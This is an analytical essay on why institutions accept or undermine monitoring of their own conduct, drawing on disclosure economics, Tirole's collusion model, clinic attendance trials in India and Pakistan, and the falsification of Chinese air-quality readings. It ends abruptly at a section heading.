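# Will institutions adopt AI monitoring tools that would expose their own misconduct?

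## Why an institution would install a tool that watches itself

Institutional monitoring means recording or checking what an organisation does so that somebody outside or above it can judge its conduct. Time clocks, cameras, pollution sensors, financial audits and software logs all serve this purpose. Much of what they record is conduct the organisation would prefer to keep to itself, such as absent staff, illegal discharges or unsafe products. The organisation also tends to have a say in whether the tool is installed and how it is run. It therefore has little obvious reason to accept such a tool, and the tool might not last if it does. Real cases range from attendance clocks for nurses in Indian clinics to the outside reviews that some artificial intelligence companies accepted in 2026.

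### The parties, the tool and the ways it fails

A restaurant keeps chicken in a walk-in cold store. Chicken stored too warm can make people ill, so the city's health department wants to know the temperature, which an electronic thermometer logs every ten minutes. The restaurant is the monitored party, meaning the person, office or company whose conduct the tool records. The health department is the principal, meaning whoever the monitored party answers to, which in other cases may be a ministry, a court or the public. The thermometer is the monitoring tool, meaning anything that records conduct or checks a claim about it, including software, logs and audits. If the owner buys the thermometer without a legal duty to, that is voluntary adoption. If a law, a court order or a superior's command requires it, the restaurant is under a mandate.

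Warm chicken can go unnoticed even with a thermometer on the wall. Sabotage means breaking, blocking or falsifying the tool or its readings, as when a cook hangs the probe in a glass of iced water. Weakening by exemption leaves the thermometer working, but the department agrees to disregard high readings during deliveries, then during the lunch rush, then on hot days, until a real fault has no consequence. Capture tends to be slower. The restaurant gains influence over whoever runs the tool or reads its results, perhaps because it pays the firm that inspects the log and could hire another. The tool may also be discontinued because a pilot project ends or a subscription lapses. Discontinuation is hard to interpret, since a manager who drops a tool for its cost and one who drops it for its findings can give the same explanation.

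Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing four things about a case. The first is who ordered the tool. Some apparent self-exposure is really one level of an organisation watching the level below, as when an owner buys a thermometer to check on the night cook. The second is who controls the record, meaning who decides who sees the data, when they see it, and what is left out. If the log goes to the owner's phone and the department gets a monthly average, the owner controls the record. The third is who can turn the tool off or decline to renew it, since that person can prevent any later finding. The fourth is what happens after a finding. A reading of 12 degrees may bring a fine, a closure, a warning letter or no response, and the kitchen staff will soon know which to expect.

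### Silence as an admission of guilt

Economists have an optimistic explanation for why an institution would volunteer to be monitored. They argue that good institutions gain by opening up, so everyone will assume that an institution that refuses is bad, and a bad one therefore gains nothing by hiding.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller who knows the quality of his goods, can prove it for free, and cannot get away with lying, but can choose how much to disclose. Suppose he sells boxes that can each hold zero to 100 apples. If he says nothing about the number, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers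 assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller says, so he does best by telling them everything. Grossman made the seller a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, so neither competition nor reputation gives him a reason to be candid.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result that year with what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party selects the data that a decision-maker sees. His examples include a regulated firm and its regulator, which brings the argument close to monitoring. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the decision-maker adopts a stance of "extreme skepticism" and the interested party discloses everything.

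For example, suppose ten firms are numbered 1 to 10, and each firm's number is its quality. Each firm knows and can prove its own quality, and customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm publishes its quality, customers expect the average and pay every firm 5.5. Firms 6 to 10 can earn more by publishing, so they do. The average among the silent firms is then 3, so firms 4 and 5 publish too. That lowers the average to 2, so firm 3 publishes, and then to 1.5, so firm 2 publishes. Only firm 1 stays silent, and it gains nothing because customers can infer that its quality is 1.

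Economists call this process unravelling. In the cold store example, a restaurant that refuses the thermometer effectively confesses, so every restaurant except the worst will install one. A law would be unnecessary, as Grossman concluded for information that costs nothing to provide. He added that broad disclosure laws can do harm, because a seller who fears being sued over an omitted fact will disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and the buyer then has to search for what matters.

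In practice, however, restaurants have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them to, as Dranove and Jin (2010) observe in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the theory and evidence. Hospitals with high rankings advertise them, while average hospitals do not. The review lists eight assumptions behind the basic result, several of them strong, and theorists have shown that the result can fail when one of them does not hold.

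### What breaks the argument

Cost is the simplest reason for firms to stay silent. Suppose each of the ten firms must pay 2 to prove its quality. Firms 8, 9 and 10 still gain by leaving the silent pool, where each firm is valued at 5.5. Firm 7 leaves next, then firm 6. Firm 5 would have 3 left after paying, the same as it gets by staying silent, so the process stops with half the firms silent. Customers can no longer assume that a silent firm is the worst, because mediocre and dreadful firms both stay silent. Grossman conceded that his theorem does not hold when disclosure is costly. The cost of a monitoring tool also goes far beyond the price of the device, since it includes staff time, legal exposure and the loss of any legitimate secrets the record would reveal. Dranove and Jin note that where cost is the only reason for silence, theory implies that compulsory disclosure is wasteful.

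The argument also needs claims that somebody can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify. Grossman's remedy was a guarantee tied to an event that both sides can observe, as when a lawyer takes a large fee for a win and a small one for a loss. Such guarantees work for breakdowns and lost cases, but they work less well when misconduct leaves no visible event, as it often does.

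Milgrom pointed to a deeper difficulty in his own model, which assumes that the buyer can verify both each item of information and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Few regulators can verify both. The health department may be able to confirm every figure in the thermometer's log without knowing that the restaurant keeps a second cold store in the basement. It also can't read everything it receives, since one reading every ten minutes comes to more than 4,000 a month. Milgrom worked out a version in which the buyer can take in only a fixed number of observations, and the seller shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, but he still knows less than he would under full disclosure, and control of the record becomes valuable.

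The most damaging exception arises when outsiders cannot be sure that a firm has any information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives this uncertainty as one reason managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without altering the firm's future earnings. Suppose the ten firms in the earlier example are joined by ten more with the same spread of quality that have never measured it, and customers cannot tell the two groups apart. The ignorant firms have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 5.5. Informed firms 1 to 4 can now hide among them. The fourteen silent firms average about 4.6, which is higher than the actual quality of any of those four, while firm 5 and everything above it still does better by publishing. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University,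 calls this protection the "benefit of doubt".

Monitoring tools fall under this exception because installing one is how an institution finds out about its own misconduct. Grossman and Milgrom both assume a seller who already knows the quality of his product. A restaurant without a thermometer has no temperature log to withhold, and its owner can truthfully say he has no record of any problem. Laws that compel publication may even encourage firms not to measure. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose all findings leads firms to gather fewer of them, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. A duty to publish may therefore reduce what anyone knows unless it comes with a duty to measure.

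But if thermometers are cheap and everyone knows it, the health department can hold the lack of one against the restaurant, and unravelling starts again one step earlier, with the decision to measure. This seems right, but it depends on the owner already having a fair idea of the temperature, since an owner who really doesn't know may have other reasons for not looking. It also depends on an audience suspicious enough to count the missing thermometer against the restaurant.

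Audiences often fail to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested the theory that they do with a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information and a receiver had to respond. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and those who expected receivers to be more credulous hid more. This matters for institutions because the public seldom gets such feedback. A diner who falls ill may never learn which meal was responsible, let alone whether the restaurant had declined to install a thermometer.

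Even a blameless institution may avoid disclosure. Dranove and Jin report from the theoretical literature that a firm with a good score today may worry that publishing it will commit the firm to publishing a worse one next year. This worry applies especially to a tool that records continuously. An entire industry may also stay silent if disclosure would put customers off the product altogether. Dranove and Jin give this as the reason no cigarette maker volunteered the long-term harms of smoking, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful than the rest.

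### When the inspector and the inspected cooperate

A principal seldom reads the tool directly and usually relies on an intermediary, such as an inspector, an accountant or a maintenance firm. One common intermediary is the third-party auditor, an outside person or firm that checks the monitored party's conduct or claims. What intermediaries report depends on who can reward them.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, a working paper that economists generally cite in its 1986 version) analysed the problem with three parties. The agent does the work and chooses how much effort to put in. The supervisor produces only information about the agent. The principal pays, and sees less than the supervisor. Tirole's examples include a bank, an auditor and a firm being taken over, as well as voters, their government and a regulated company.

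His main illustration is a workshop. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and a production engineer examines a sample and reports the number of faults. The principal sees only that pieces arrive. If every payment is visible, the solution is easy. The principal pays the engineer the same wage whatever the report, which removes any reason to lie, and pays the worker less when the engineer finds more faults. The principal then knows as much as if he had inspected the sample himself.

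Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer, and that a clean report is worth 100 to the worker (the figures are invented). The engineer loses nothing by leaving out the faults, so a gift of 20 makes both of them better off. Tying the engineer's pay to the report does not help, because the two will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it. In this example the principal gets no information however much it pays, and would do better not to employ an engineer.

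Tirole thought that most side payments would not involve cash. He cited the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers, which made it very hard to learn from them what went on in their shops. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended the model to a cruder bargain, made earlier in the process, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring before there is any result to misreport. An example would be an inspector who, in return for a favor, never downloads the thermometer's log.

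Tirole made clear that the workshop is an extreme case. If the principal can later see some sign of true quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it to give the engineer a reason to be strict. A health department that hears about food poisoning has a check on its inspectors that Tirole's principal lacks. Tirole also argued that long acquaintance helps supervisors and agents collude, and he saw this as a reason that consulting firms exist and that civil servants move from post to post.

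Markets for inspection have the same weakness. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agency that rates them, which gives the agency a motive to be generous. The agencies' defenders say the agencies are reluctant to downgrade because their policy is to look past the business cycle. Garages that test exhaust emissions may pass failing cars to attract customers. Dranove and Jin found no reliable solution in the theoretical literature. Competition among certifiers can make matters worse by letting sellers shop around, and concern for reputation can make a garage more lenient, since customers seek out garages known for easy passes. Many motor vehicle departments test the garages anonymously, but the departments may need checking too.

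Part of a sensor's appeal is that nobody can bribe it. But people still calibrate it, store its data and decide which readings count, and they could be bribed, like Tirole's engineer.

### A rough condition for adoption

A single inequality can hold most of these considerations together. It is an illustration and not an estimate, and the numbers below are invented. An institution adopts the tool if

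V > qL − rM

Here V is the value of being trusted, which might come as customers, funding or lighter regulation. The chance that the tool exposes misconduct is q, and L is the loss if it does. The chance that the misconduct surfaces anyway, through a sick customer or a disgruntled cook, is r, and M is the resulting loss. An institution can expect V − qL if it adopts the tool and −rM if it refuses. It does better by adopting when V − qL > −rM, which rearranges to V + rM > qL.

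Let V = 2, q = 0.5, L = 10 and M = 15. M is larger than L on the assumption that a scandal that breaks on its own brings victims and a suspicion of concealment. If r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, which is more than 2, so the restaurant refuses the thermometer. If r = 0.3, it is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the restaurant installs one. The decision switches at r = 0.2. The two cases differ only in how likely the owner is to be found out by other means, so journalists, whistleblowers and rival sources of data may do more for voluntary adoption than any improvement in the tool.

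For an institution with nothing to hide, q and r are both close to zero, so installing the tool is worthwhile whenever V exceeds the cost of the device. This is the unravelling argument again. In harder cases q is substantial, and the owner can change the terms of the inequality after agreeing to the tool. Repairing the cold store lowers q, which is the result the health department wants, but the glass of iced water lowers it too. Exemptions lower L, and capture can lower q or L. An owner who expects to discontinue the tool in a year may collect much of V while facing only a year of risk.

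If the restaurant that refused at r = 0.1 could lower q from 0.5 to 0.3 with a little tampering, the right-hand side would fall to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and adopting the tool would become worthwhile. (This ignores the chance that misconduct the tool misses will surface later, which would make tampering less attractive.) An institution may therefore volunteer for a tool because it expects to defeat it, so the number of adopters is poor evidence of how many have agreed to real scrutiny.

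A mandate adds a penalty for refusal. With the original figures and r = 0.1, any penalty above 1.5 is enough to get the owner to install the thermometer. The owner still gains as much as before from a lower q, so the department would still need to check where the probe is hanging.

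## Attendance monitoring in Indian and Pakistani clinics

Public clinics in rural India and Pakistan often have no nurse or doctor present during opening hours, because staff collect their salaries without coming to work. Officials have tried to stop this with time clocks, fingerprint readers and smartphones, and economists have tested these measures in randomised trials. Senior officials ordered or approved the monitoring in each of the government schemes, so clinic staff were required to take part. Whether anyone acted on the records depended largely on mid-level officials, who had to keep working with the staff.

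### Time stamps for nurses in Udaipur

The smallest public clinics in Udaipur, a district of the Indian state of Rajasthan, are called subcentres. Each has at least one nurse and is supposed to be open six hours a day, six days a week. Surveyors who visited weekly for more than a year in 2002 and 2003 found the subcentres closed 56% of the time. The nurse was on duty somewhere nearby in only 12% of those cases.

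Seva Mandir, a local NGO, had already reduced absence among its own teachers and offered to do the same for the government's nurses. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes the trial that followed. The district ordered every nurse to be at her centre on Mondays, with no meetings or field visits. Seva Mandir monitored Monday attendance at 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres, with 39 similar centres as the comparison group. In a smaller trial, it monitored nurses on yearly contracts at 16 of 28 two-nurse centres, three days a week.

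Each monitored centre had a password-protected machine, locked in a case, that stamped the time and date. At 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m., the nurse had to sign and stamp a register fixed to the wall. The district's chief medical health officer announced that a nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence, and would be suspended after a second such month.

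Seva Mandir had no power over anyone's pay. Its staff collected the registers each month, counted the absences and reported them to the chief medical health officer and to the primary health centre, the larger clinic that supervised the nurse. Officials at the primary health centre then decided which absences to excuse and whether to dock the nurse's wages.

Field officers measured true attendance by making unannounced visits and photographing the nurse if they could find her. From May to October 2006, nurses in the monitored single-nurse centres were present on 59% of Monday visits, compared with 30% in the comparison centres. From November to the following June, both figures were 43%. By July 2007, attendance in the monitored centres had fallen to about 25%, below the level in centres with no machine. The contract nurses' advantage lasted longer, but it had also disappeared by the end.

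The size of the early gain is uncertain. Field officers only started visiting the comparison centres in September 2006, so the 30% figure is based on two months of data. The estimated gap also has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The later decline is easier to trace because the registers record how it happened.

### How exempt days replaced absences

In February 2006, the registers showed the contract nurses present for a full or half day on about 55% of monitored days, absent on almost 20%, excused on about 17%, and reporting a machine problem on about 3%. Casual leave made up the rest. Recorded presence fell over the following months, and the surprise visits confirmed the decline, but recorded absence did not rise. Instead, the registers listed more "exempt days" and "machine problems". Few nurses lost pay in the later months, although far more were staying at home.

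The machine problems were mostly sabotage. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until Seva Mandir repaired or replaced it, and she had to be at the centre to meet its staff before they could do that. So she could break the machine and stop coming. Some machines "looked as if they had been hurled into a wall", and nurses had told Seva Mandir that they would break them. In September 2007 Seva Mandir began requiring nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days.

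A day away from the centre for a government meeting, a survey or other health work counted as a day present if the nurse's supervisor accepted it as exempt. Suppose a contract nurse has 12 monitored days in a month and comes in on four (the figures are invented). She has missed more than half, so she should lose pay for all eight days she missed. If her supervisor accepts that she spent two of those days on immunisation work, her recorded absences fall to six, which is exactly half, and she loses no pay.

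This is weakening by exemption. It did not require anyone to capture Seva Mandir, which kept delivering its reports, or to change the official penalties. In the inequality from the previous section, the chance of detection q stayed high for a nurse whose machine still worked, but her loss L fell to zero.

Banerjee and colleagues tried to find out whether the nurses really had more outside work. The primary health centres would not share their lists of exempt days, but the number of official meetings had not increased. The increase was in exemptions for field activities such as surveys, where nobody could check whether the nurse had turned up. Excuses that the head of the district health administration had ruled out also reappeared in the registers, including "case mobilization", a euphemism for encouraging people to be sterilised. Exemptions increased even in the single-nurse centres, where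 Mondays were supposed to be free of outside duties.

Either supervisors were giving nurses excuses, or nurses were inventing them and supervisors were letting them stand. Banerjee and colleagues treat these as equivalent, because a nurse could not keep claiming false exemptions without the supervisor's complicity. Seva Mandir also gave the chief medical health officer, who could have acted, graphs showing that exemptions were rising.

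The health officials probably excused the nurses' absences to avoid trouble. The head of the district had proposed penalising absence, and the officials below him probably could not refuse, but they also had to deal with the nurses' complaints. Cancelling the scheme openly would have been embarrassing, since it required nurses to come to work only half the time. Excusing the absences had the same effect and kept the paperwork in order, so the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone. The officials' behaviour is a good fit for Tirole's model of supervisors who side with the people they supervise, and it required no bribe.

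Patients did little to stop it. Open centres had fewer than one patient in them on average, and the number did not rise when nurses' attendance improved. Most villagers had already turned to private doctors and traditional healers, and many suspected that the nurses cared only about sterilisation. Nurse absence was already public knowledge in Udaipur, where the survey results had been discussed openly. The machines added evidence good enough to justify a pay cut, but the exemptions removed that justification.

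### Fingerprint readers in Karnataka

Karnataka, a better-off state in southern India, tried a more sophisticated machine a few years later. Its National Rural Health Mission, the department that leads rural health services, conceived the system and raised the money before researchers became involved. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) evaluated the system in five districts, where 140 of 322 primary health centres, chosen at random, received a fingerprint reader connected to a mobile phone. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and the phone sent the data to the state capital each day.

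The department wanted to enforce decades-old leave rules. Staff could save up to 30 days of "earned leave" a year and later exchange unused days for money, so someone who stayed at home without recording it got the day off and kept its cash value. Before the trial, surprise visits found doctors at work only 36% of the time, yet they rarely took formal leave.

Across all medical staff, presence rose from about 37% to 43%, a relative increase of 15%. It rose by 18% among nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists, with no detectable change among doctors. Much of the gain came between 9 and 10 in the morning, and nurses said they had started catching earlier buses.

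These gains came almost entirely without penalties. Dhaliwal, Hanna and Toole admit in an article on the trial that they had expected the system to fail, because absent staff generally lost no leave and nobody received a reward for good attendance. Nurses may have improved because they feared looking delinquent to their superiors. They increased their presence mainly during hours when the doctor was also there to notice. Doctors had less to fear, since their supervisors, the sub-district officers, expected them to come in only about 16 days a month.

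Exemptions reappeared as well. Doctors could excuse themselves for up to five full days a month, a limit the state had raised from three while designing the programme. Further exemptions needed the sub-district officer's approval. The state repeatedly told these officers that approvals should be rare, but they approved almost every request. The director of the rural health mission berated them three times by video conference for poor attendance. They apologised profusely and promised to follow up, but attendance did not change in the following days.

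Even a determined officer would have found it hard to punish an absent employee. He first had to send a memo asking the employee to explain. He could then deduct ordinary leave through the doctor, who kept the leave records. To deduct earned leave, he had to give a second notice, wait for a reply and send a request with his reasons to a director in the state capital, who could forward it to another department. These rules covered all state employees, so the health department could not easily change them.

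The records were also too incomplete for strict enforcement. The equipment was working in only 66% of surprise checks, and when it wasn't, the phone was often missing or uncharged. The system once shut down because the government forgot to pay the phone bill. In 43% of cases where surveyors found someone at work, that person had recorded no fingerprint that day, so docking leave automatically would have punished many people who had come in.

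### The case for leniency

State officials said they were reluctant to press doctors on attendance because they feared losing them. The fear was reasonable, since a fifth of the centres already had a vacant doctor's post and private hospitals in the cities paid more. For many doctors, lax attendance was one of the few attractions of a rural government job. The official rules required staff to work seven days a week, with a half day on Sundays. Local supervisors thought this unreasonable and blamed politicians who wanted to please voters.

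The trial produced some evidence that monitoring drives staff away. Newly hired nurses, technicians and pharmacists were less likely to take posts in the monitored centres, which ended up with about 3% fewer of these workers. Doctors and nurses in the monitored centres were also less satisfied with their jobs on several measures, including their weekly time off. The centres did not lose doctors, but nobody had penalised them, so it is unclear how many would have left under enforcement. Such departures could leave patients worse off, because a doctor who comes in a third of the time may be better than an empty post.

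Patients seem to have gained something from the extra attendance. The share of babies with low birth weight fell by 4.6 percentage points from about 18%, although the estimate is only weakly significant. But mothers near the monitored centres paid more for deliveries and knew less about the state benefits they were owed. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff compensated for the burden of monitoring by charging patients extra or keeping their benefits. If a tool records only attendance, staff may shift their misconduct to things it does not record.

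The state had planned to extend the system to every centre. By the end of the trial, the official who introduced it had left the post, and his successors had other priorities. Senior officials wound down the pilot, saying that nobody at any political or bureaucratic level was able or willing to enforce the penalties. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*, a case study by the research centre that ran the field evaluation, praises the decision and estimates that it saved $604,000 on the initial equipment alone. The decision seems right for a system whose findings nobody meant to use. But the government's main complaint was that doctors' attendance had not improved, and it had never tried penalising the doctors. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that the state could instead require doctors to attend on fewer days and enforce that requirement.

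### Cameras in Seva Mandir's schools

Seva Mandir's earlier scheme for its own teachers worked far better in the same district with similar technology. The NGO ran informal schools, each with one teacher and about 20 pupils, and its teachers were absent 44% of the time. According to J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India*, Seva Mandir gave a random half of the teachers a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and showed enough children.

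*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) compares teachers with and without cameras to monitor their attendance. Those without cameras earned 1,000 rupees a month. Those with cameras were guaranteed 500 rupees plus an attendance bonus of 50 rupees a day, so they earned between 500 and 1,300 rupees a month. Surprise visits found 79% of the teachers with cameras at work, against 58% of the others. Their pupils' test scores also rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

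None of the teachers broke the seals on the cameras. They had less reason to than the nurses, because a teacher whose camera failed received credit only for the first day, while a broken machine could leave a nurse unmonitored for weeks.

Seva Mandir also employed the teachers, read the photographs and paid the wages. It wanted the rule enforced, and no supervisor with other loyalties could stop the attendance record from determining pay. In the nurses' scheme, Seva Mandir still collected the data, but officials decided the nurses' pay, and they had not asked for the scheme and had to deal with its effects.

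The comparison can't isolate the effect of the employer's will, because the programs also differed in other ways. Seva Mandir could rewrite its teachers' contracts, while a health department bound by civil service rules could not. Its teachers could also earn more than their old salary by coming in often, while the nurses could only lose pay. About 60 schools are also much easier to run from one office than a state health system.

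### Smartphones for health inspectors in Punjab

Officials in Punjab, a Pakistani province of about 100 million people, monitored the government inspectors who are supposed to visit each of its 2,496 basic rural clinics every month. Before the monitoring began, only 23% of clinics had received their monthly visit, and 24% had a doctor present. A programme called "Monitoring the Monitors" replaced the inspectors' paper forms with a smartphone app that recorded the time and place of each visit. Inspectors also had to photograph themselves with every staff member they marked as present. The results went straight to an online dashboard for senior health officials.

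Photographs and location stamps guard against false reports, which can be very common. IGC's *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* (2026) describes a study in which about one in ten reports that frontline health workers filed on Mondays were false, rising to about two thirds by Saturday as deadlines approached. Paying workers a steady amount for each visit reduced the number of false reports.

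*Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the Punjab programme in 18 of 35 districts, chosen at random. After six months, 51.9% of clinics in those districts had been inspected in the previous month, against 25.5% in the other districts. After a year the figures were 33.8% and 23.5%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The extra inspections produced no clear improvement in staff attendance. The province nevertheless extended the system to all its districts, and it was still running in 2020.

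The researchers also tested whether senior officials used the dashboard. They programmed it to highlight a clinic in red if an inspector had found three or more of its seven staff absent, and told nobody the threshold. A clinic with three staff absent probably differs little from one with two absent, so a later difference between them should reflect the highlighting. On surprise visits a few weeks later, doctors were present at 41.3% of the highlighted clinics and 23.6% of the others. The effect weakened and lost statistical significance when the comparison included clinics further from the threshold, but the result still suggests that some officials acted when the dashboard highlighted a clinic.

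### Doctors with political friends

Whether officials could act depended on local politics. For *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (2022), Callen, Gulzar and colleagues interviewed 34 of the province's 36 senior district health officials and all 116 inspectors then in post. Forty percent said an influential person had pressed them or a colleague to spare an underperforming employee or to give someone a preferred posting. Inspectors reported an average of about six instances of interference in the least competitive third of constituencies, and between one and two in the most competitive third.

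Politicians have good reasons to protect clinic staff. Staff often help draw up voter lists and oversee polling, and some doctors campaign for candidates. Politicians can also show voters that they get things done by arranging a comfortable posting for a doctor. In districts without the smartphone system, doctors who personally knew their member of the provincial assembly were about 18 percentage points less likely to be at work.

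The red highlighting raised doctors' attendance by about 36 points in the most competitive third of constituencies and had no detectable benefit elsewhere. In the competitive constituencies, only doctors without a connection to their local politician came to work more. The smartphone programme as a whole had no clear effect across all doctors, but it raised attendance by about 27 points among unconnected doctors in competitive constituencies.

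These estimates come from small samples, with 130 inspection reports in the main comparison of highlighted clinics and 91 in the comparison by doctors' connections. Political connections were not randomly assigned, so connected doctors may differ in other ways that make them less likely to turn up. But the officials' accounts of interference support the same conclusion, and connections would explain why better information changed so little in places where one politician was secure.

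Callen and colleagues suggest publishing the dashboard so that voters could see which clinics had no doctor and punish politicians who protected absentees. Politicians objected to publication during the experiment, and the dashboard remained visible only to health officials.

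## Air-pollution monitors in Chinese cities

Chinese cities have to meet air-quality targets, and until about 2013 their governments also controlled the readings used to check whether they did. The central government then ordered every city to connect its monitoring stations to a national network. The monitored party here is the city government, and the principal is the environment ministry in Beijing. The mandate made the readings much more accurate, but local officials found new ways to lower them. Some interfered with the sensors, and others seem to have won over the firms that ran the stations by giving them business.

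### Why cities under-reported pollution

A city leader's promotion depends partly on meeting targets set by higher officials. These have long included economic growth and, since 2005, environmental performance. The two conflict in a city full of steel mills and cement plants, but false readings could make a leader appear to meet both. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) explains that falsifying readings was easy because local environmental bureaus collected and submitted the data without outside validation. They could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number.

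In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly measurements of fine particles, and consulates in four other cities later did the same. Their figures were usually higher than the government's, and the public began to doubt the official data. In the inequality from the first section, these readings raised r, the chance that misconduct comes to light anyway. The central government, which probably had less to fear from accurate readings than the cities did, tightened its air-quality standards in 2012. It then made cities automate their stations in three waves, the last of which ended in November 2014.

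Automation changed how stations reported their readings but not the instruments they used to measure PM10. These particles, up to 10 micrometres across, affected a city's score more than any other pollutant. Stations now sent their readings to the ministry in real time, and the same figures appeared on government websites and phone apps. If a station's readings differed from those of nearby stations, the system alerted officials in Beijing.

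### The jump in reported pollution

Greenstone and colleagues found the exact automation date for 654 stations in 123 cities and used a method called regression discontinuity. The method fits one line to the readings before that date and another to the readings after it, then measures the gap between the lines on the date itself. If the first line ends at 65 and the second starts at 100, the gap is 35. Air pollution also depends on weather, traffic and factories, but these should not change abruptly on the day a station is automated, so the most likely cause of the gap is the change in who controls the data.

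The average gap was 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after automation. Readings remained higher for at least the following year. The later journal version averages the estimates city by city, which gives 28.2 micrograms, or about 30%, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

The air itself had not become dirtier. NASA satellites measure how much sunlight airborne particles block, and a city government cannot alter that figure. Neither the satellite measurements nor the readings at the US consulates jumped when the stations went online. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not clearly change. This pattern fits deliberate under-reporting. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from falsifying the other two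 pollutants.

Under-reporting was common but not universal. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer cities and more polluted cities under-reported more. The share of a city's officials convicted of corruption predicted under-reporting poorly, which suggests that pressure to meet the targets mattered more than general dishonesty.

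About half of the first-wave cities automated before their deadline. This is consistent with the unravelling argument, in which those with the least to hide voluntarily disclose first. But Greenstone and colleagues worried that cities might also have gone early to choose a season when falling pollution would disguise the correction. The 84 cities that waited for their deadline had a larger average jump, of 57 micrograms, but most of them belonged to the second wave, where the jumps were larger anyway.

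### Cotton and mist cannons

Once readings went straight to Beijing, officials who wanted lower readings had to change the air that reached the sensors. The best-documented case is from Xi'an, in northwest China. In February 2016, a station in the city's Chang'an district moved to the roof of a university building. The head of the district's monitoring unit used the move to get the station's key and memorise the password, according to a summary of the judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law.

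He and three subordinates then tampered with the equipment 28 times by early March, usually by stuffing cotton into the samplers, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). He testified that the director of the district's environmental protection bureau had told them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". Investigators later found ten cotton face masks in his office, five of them cut into pieces.

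Readings from nearby stations exposed the tampering. On the evening of 5 March, PM10 at the Chang'an station fell from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures in a routine audit. Officials in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, moved their samplers out of view of the security cameras before inserting cotton balls. But their station then reported about 15 micrograms of PM2.5, the finer particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, while other sites in the district reported more than four times as much.

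Seven people from the two districts went to prison for 15 to 22 months. In the Chang'an case, the court reasoned that an air sampler is part of a computer system, so blocking one with cotton is the crime of disrupting a computer system. The most senior of the seven were the two district bureau chiefs. None was a city leader, although city leaders' careers depended on the readings.

Other officials sprayed water near the monitors. Cities use mist cannons, which spray fine droplets into the air, to control construction dust. Engineers estimate that a cannon can lower PM10 by 20% and PM2.5 by 5%, according to Sixth Tone. In Shizuishan, also in the northwest, workers ran one for several days in December around a station on top of the environmental protection bureau. The water ran down the building and froze, and pictures of the ice spread online, China Daily reported. Two officials responsible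 for the cannon received public warnings. In Shaoyang, in Hunan province, the city government sent two anti-dust trucks to spray near two stations during a bout of smog, according to Caixin (2018).

The ministry found water spraying at nine stations in seven cities in December 2017 and January 2018. It removed or demoted some of the officials responsible and gave others warnings or demerits (Hou, 2018, *Air quality data faked; officials punished*). These penalties were much lighter than the prison terms in Xi'an.

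### Cleaner air around the monitors

A city could also improve its score legally by cleaning the air around its stations. The ministry judges a city by the average of its station readings, so smoke that does not reach a station does not affect the score.

*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite estimates of PM2.5 across China from 2008 to 2017. Before automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor followed the same trend as pollution in unmonitored areas. Afterwards, it was 3.2% lower by comparison. The effect on the city as a whole was small and not statistically significant.

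Cities openly targeted pollution near the monitors. Yang and colleagues found 121 policy documents from 72 cities that called for measures there, such as limits on coal burning and traffic. Satellite heat readings showed a 10.1% fall in the probability of industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a monitor, relative to unmonitored areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, perhaps because cities were spraying water there. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was wider in cities that had falsified data before automation and in cities whose leaders had better prospects of promotion.

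Only the spraying is sabotage. The readings are otherwise accurate, and people who live near a station breathe cleaner air. But the readings make the rest of the city look cleaner than it is, and the benefits go mainly to richer urban districts, which have more monitors.

### Six outside firms

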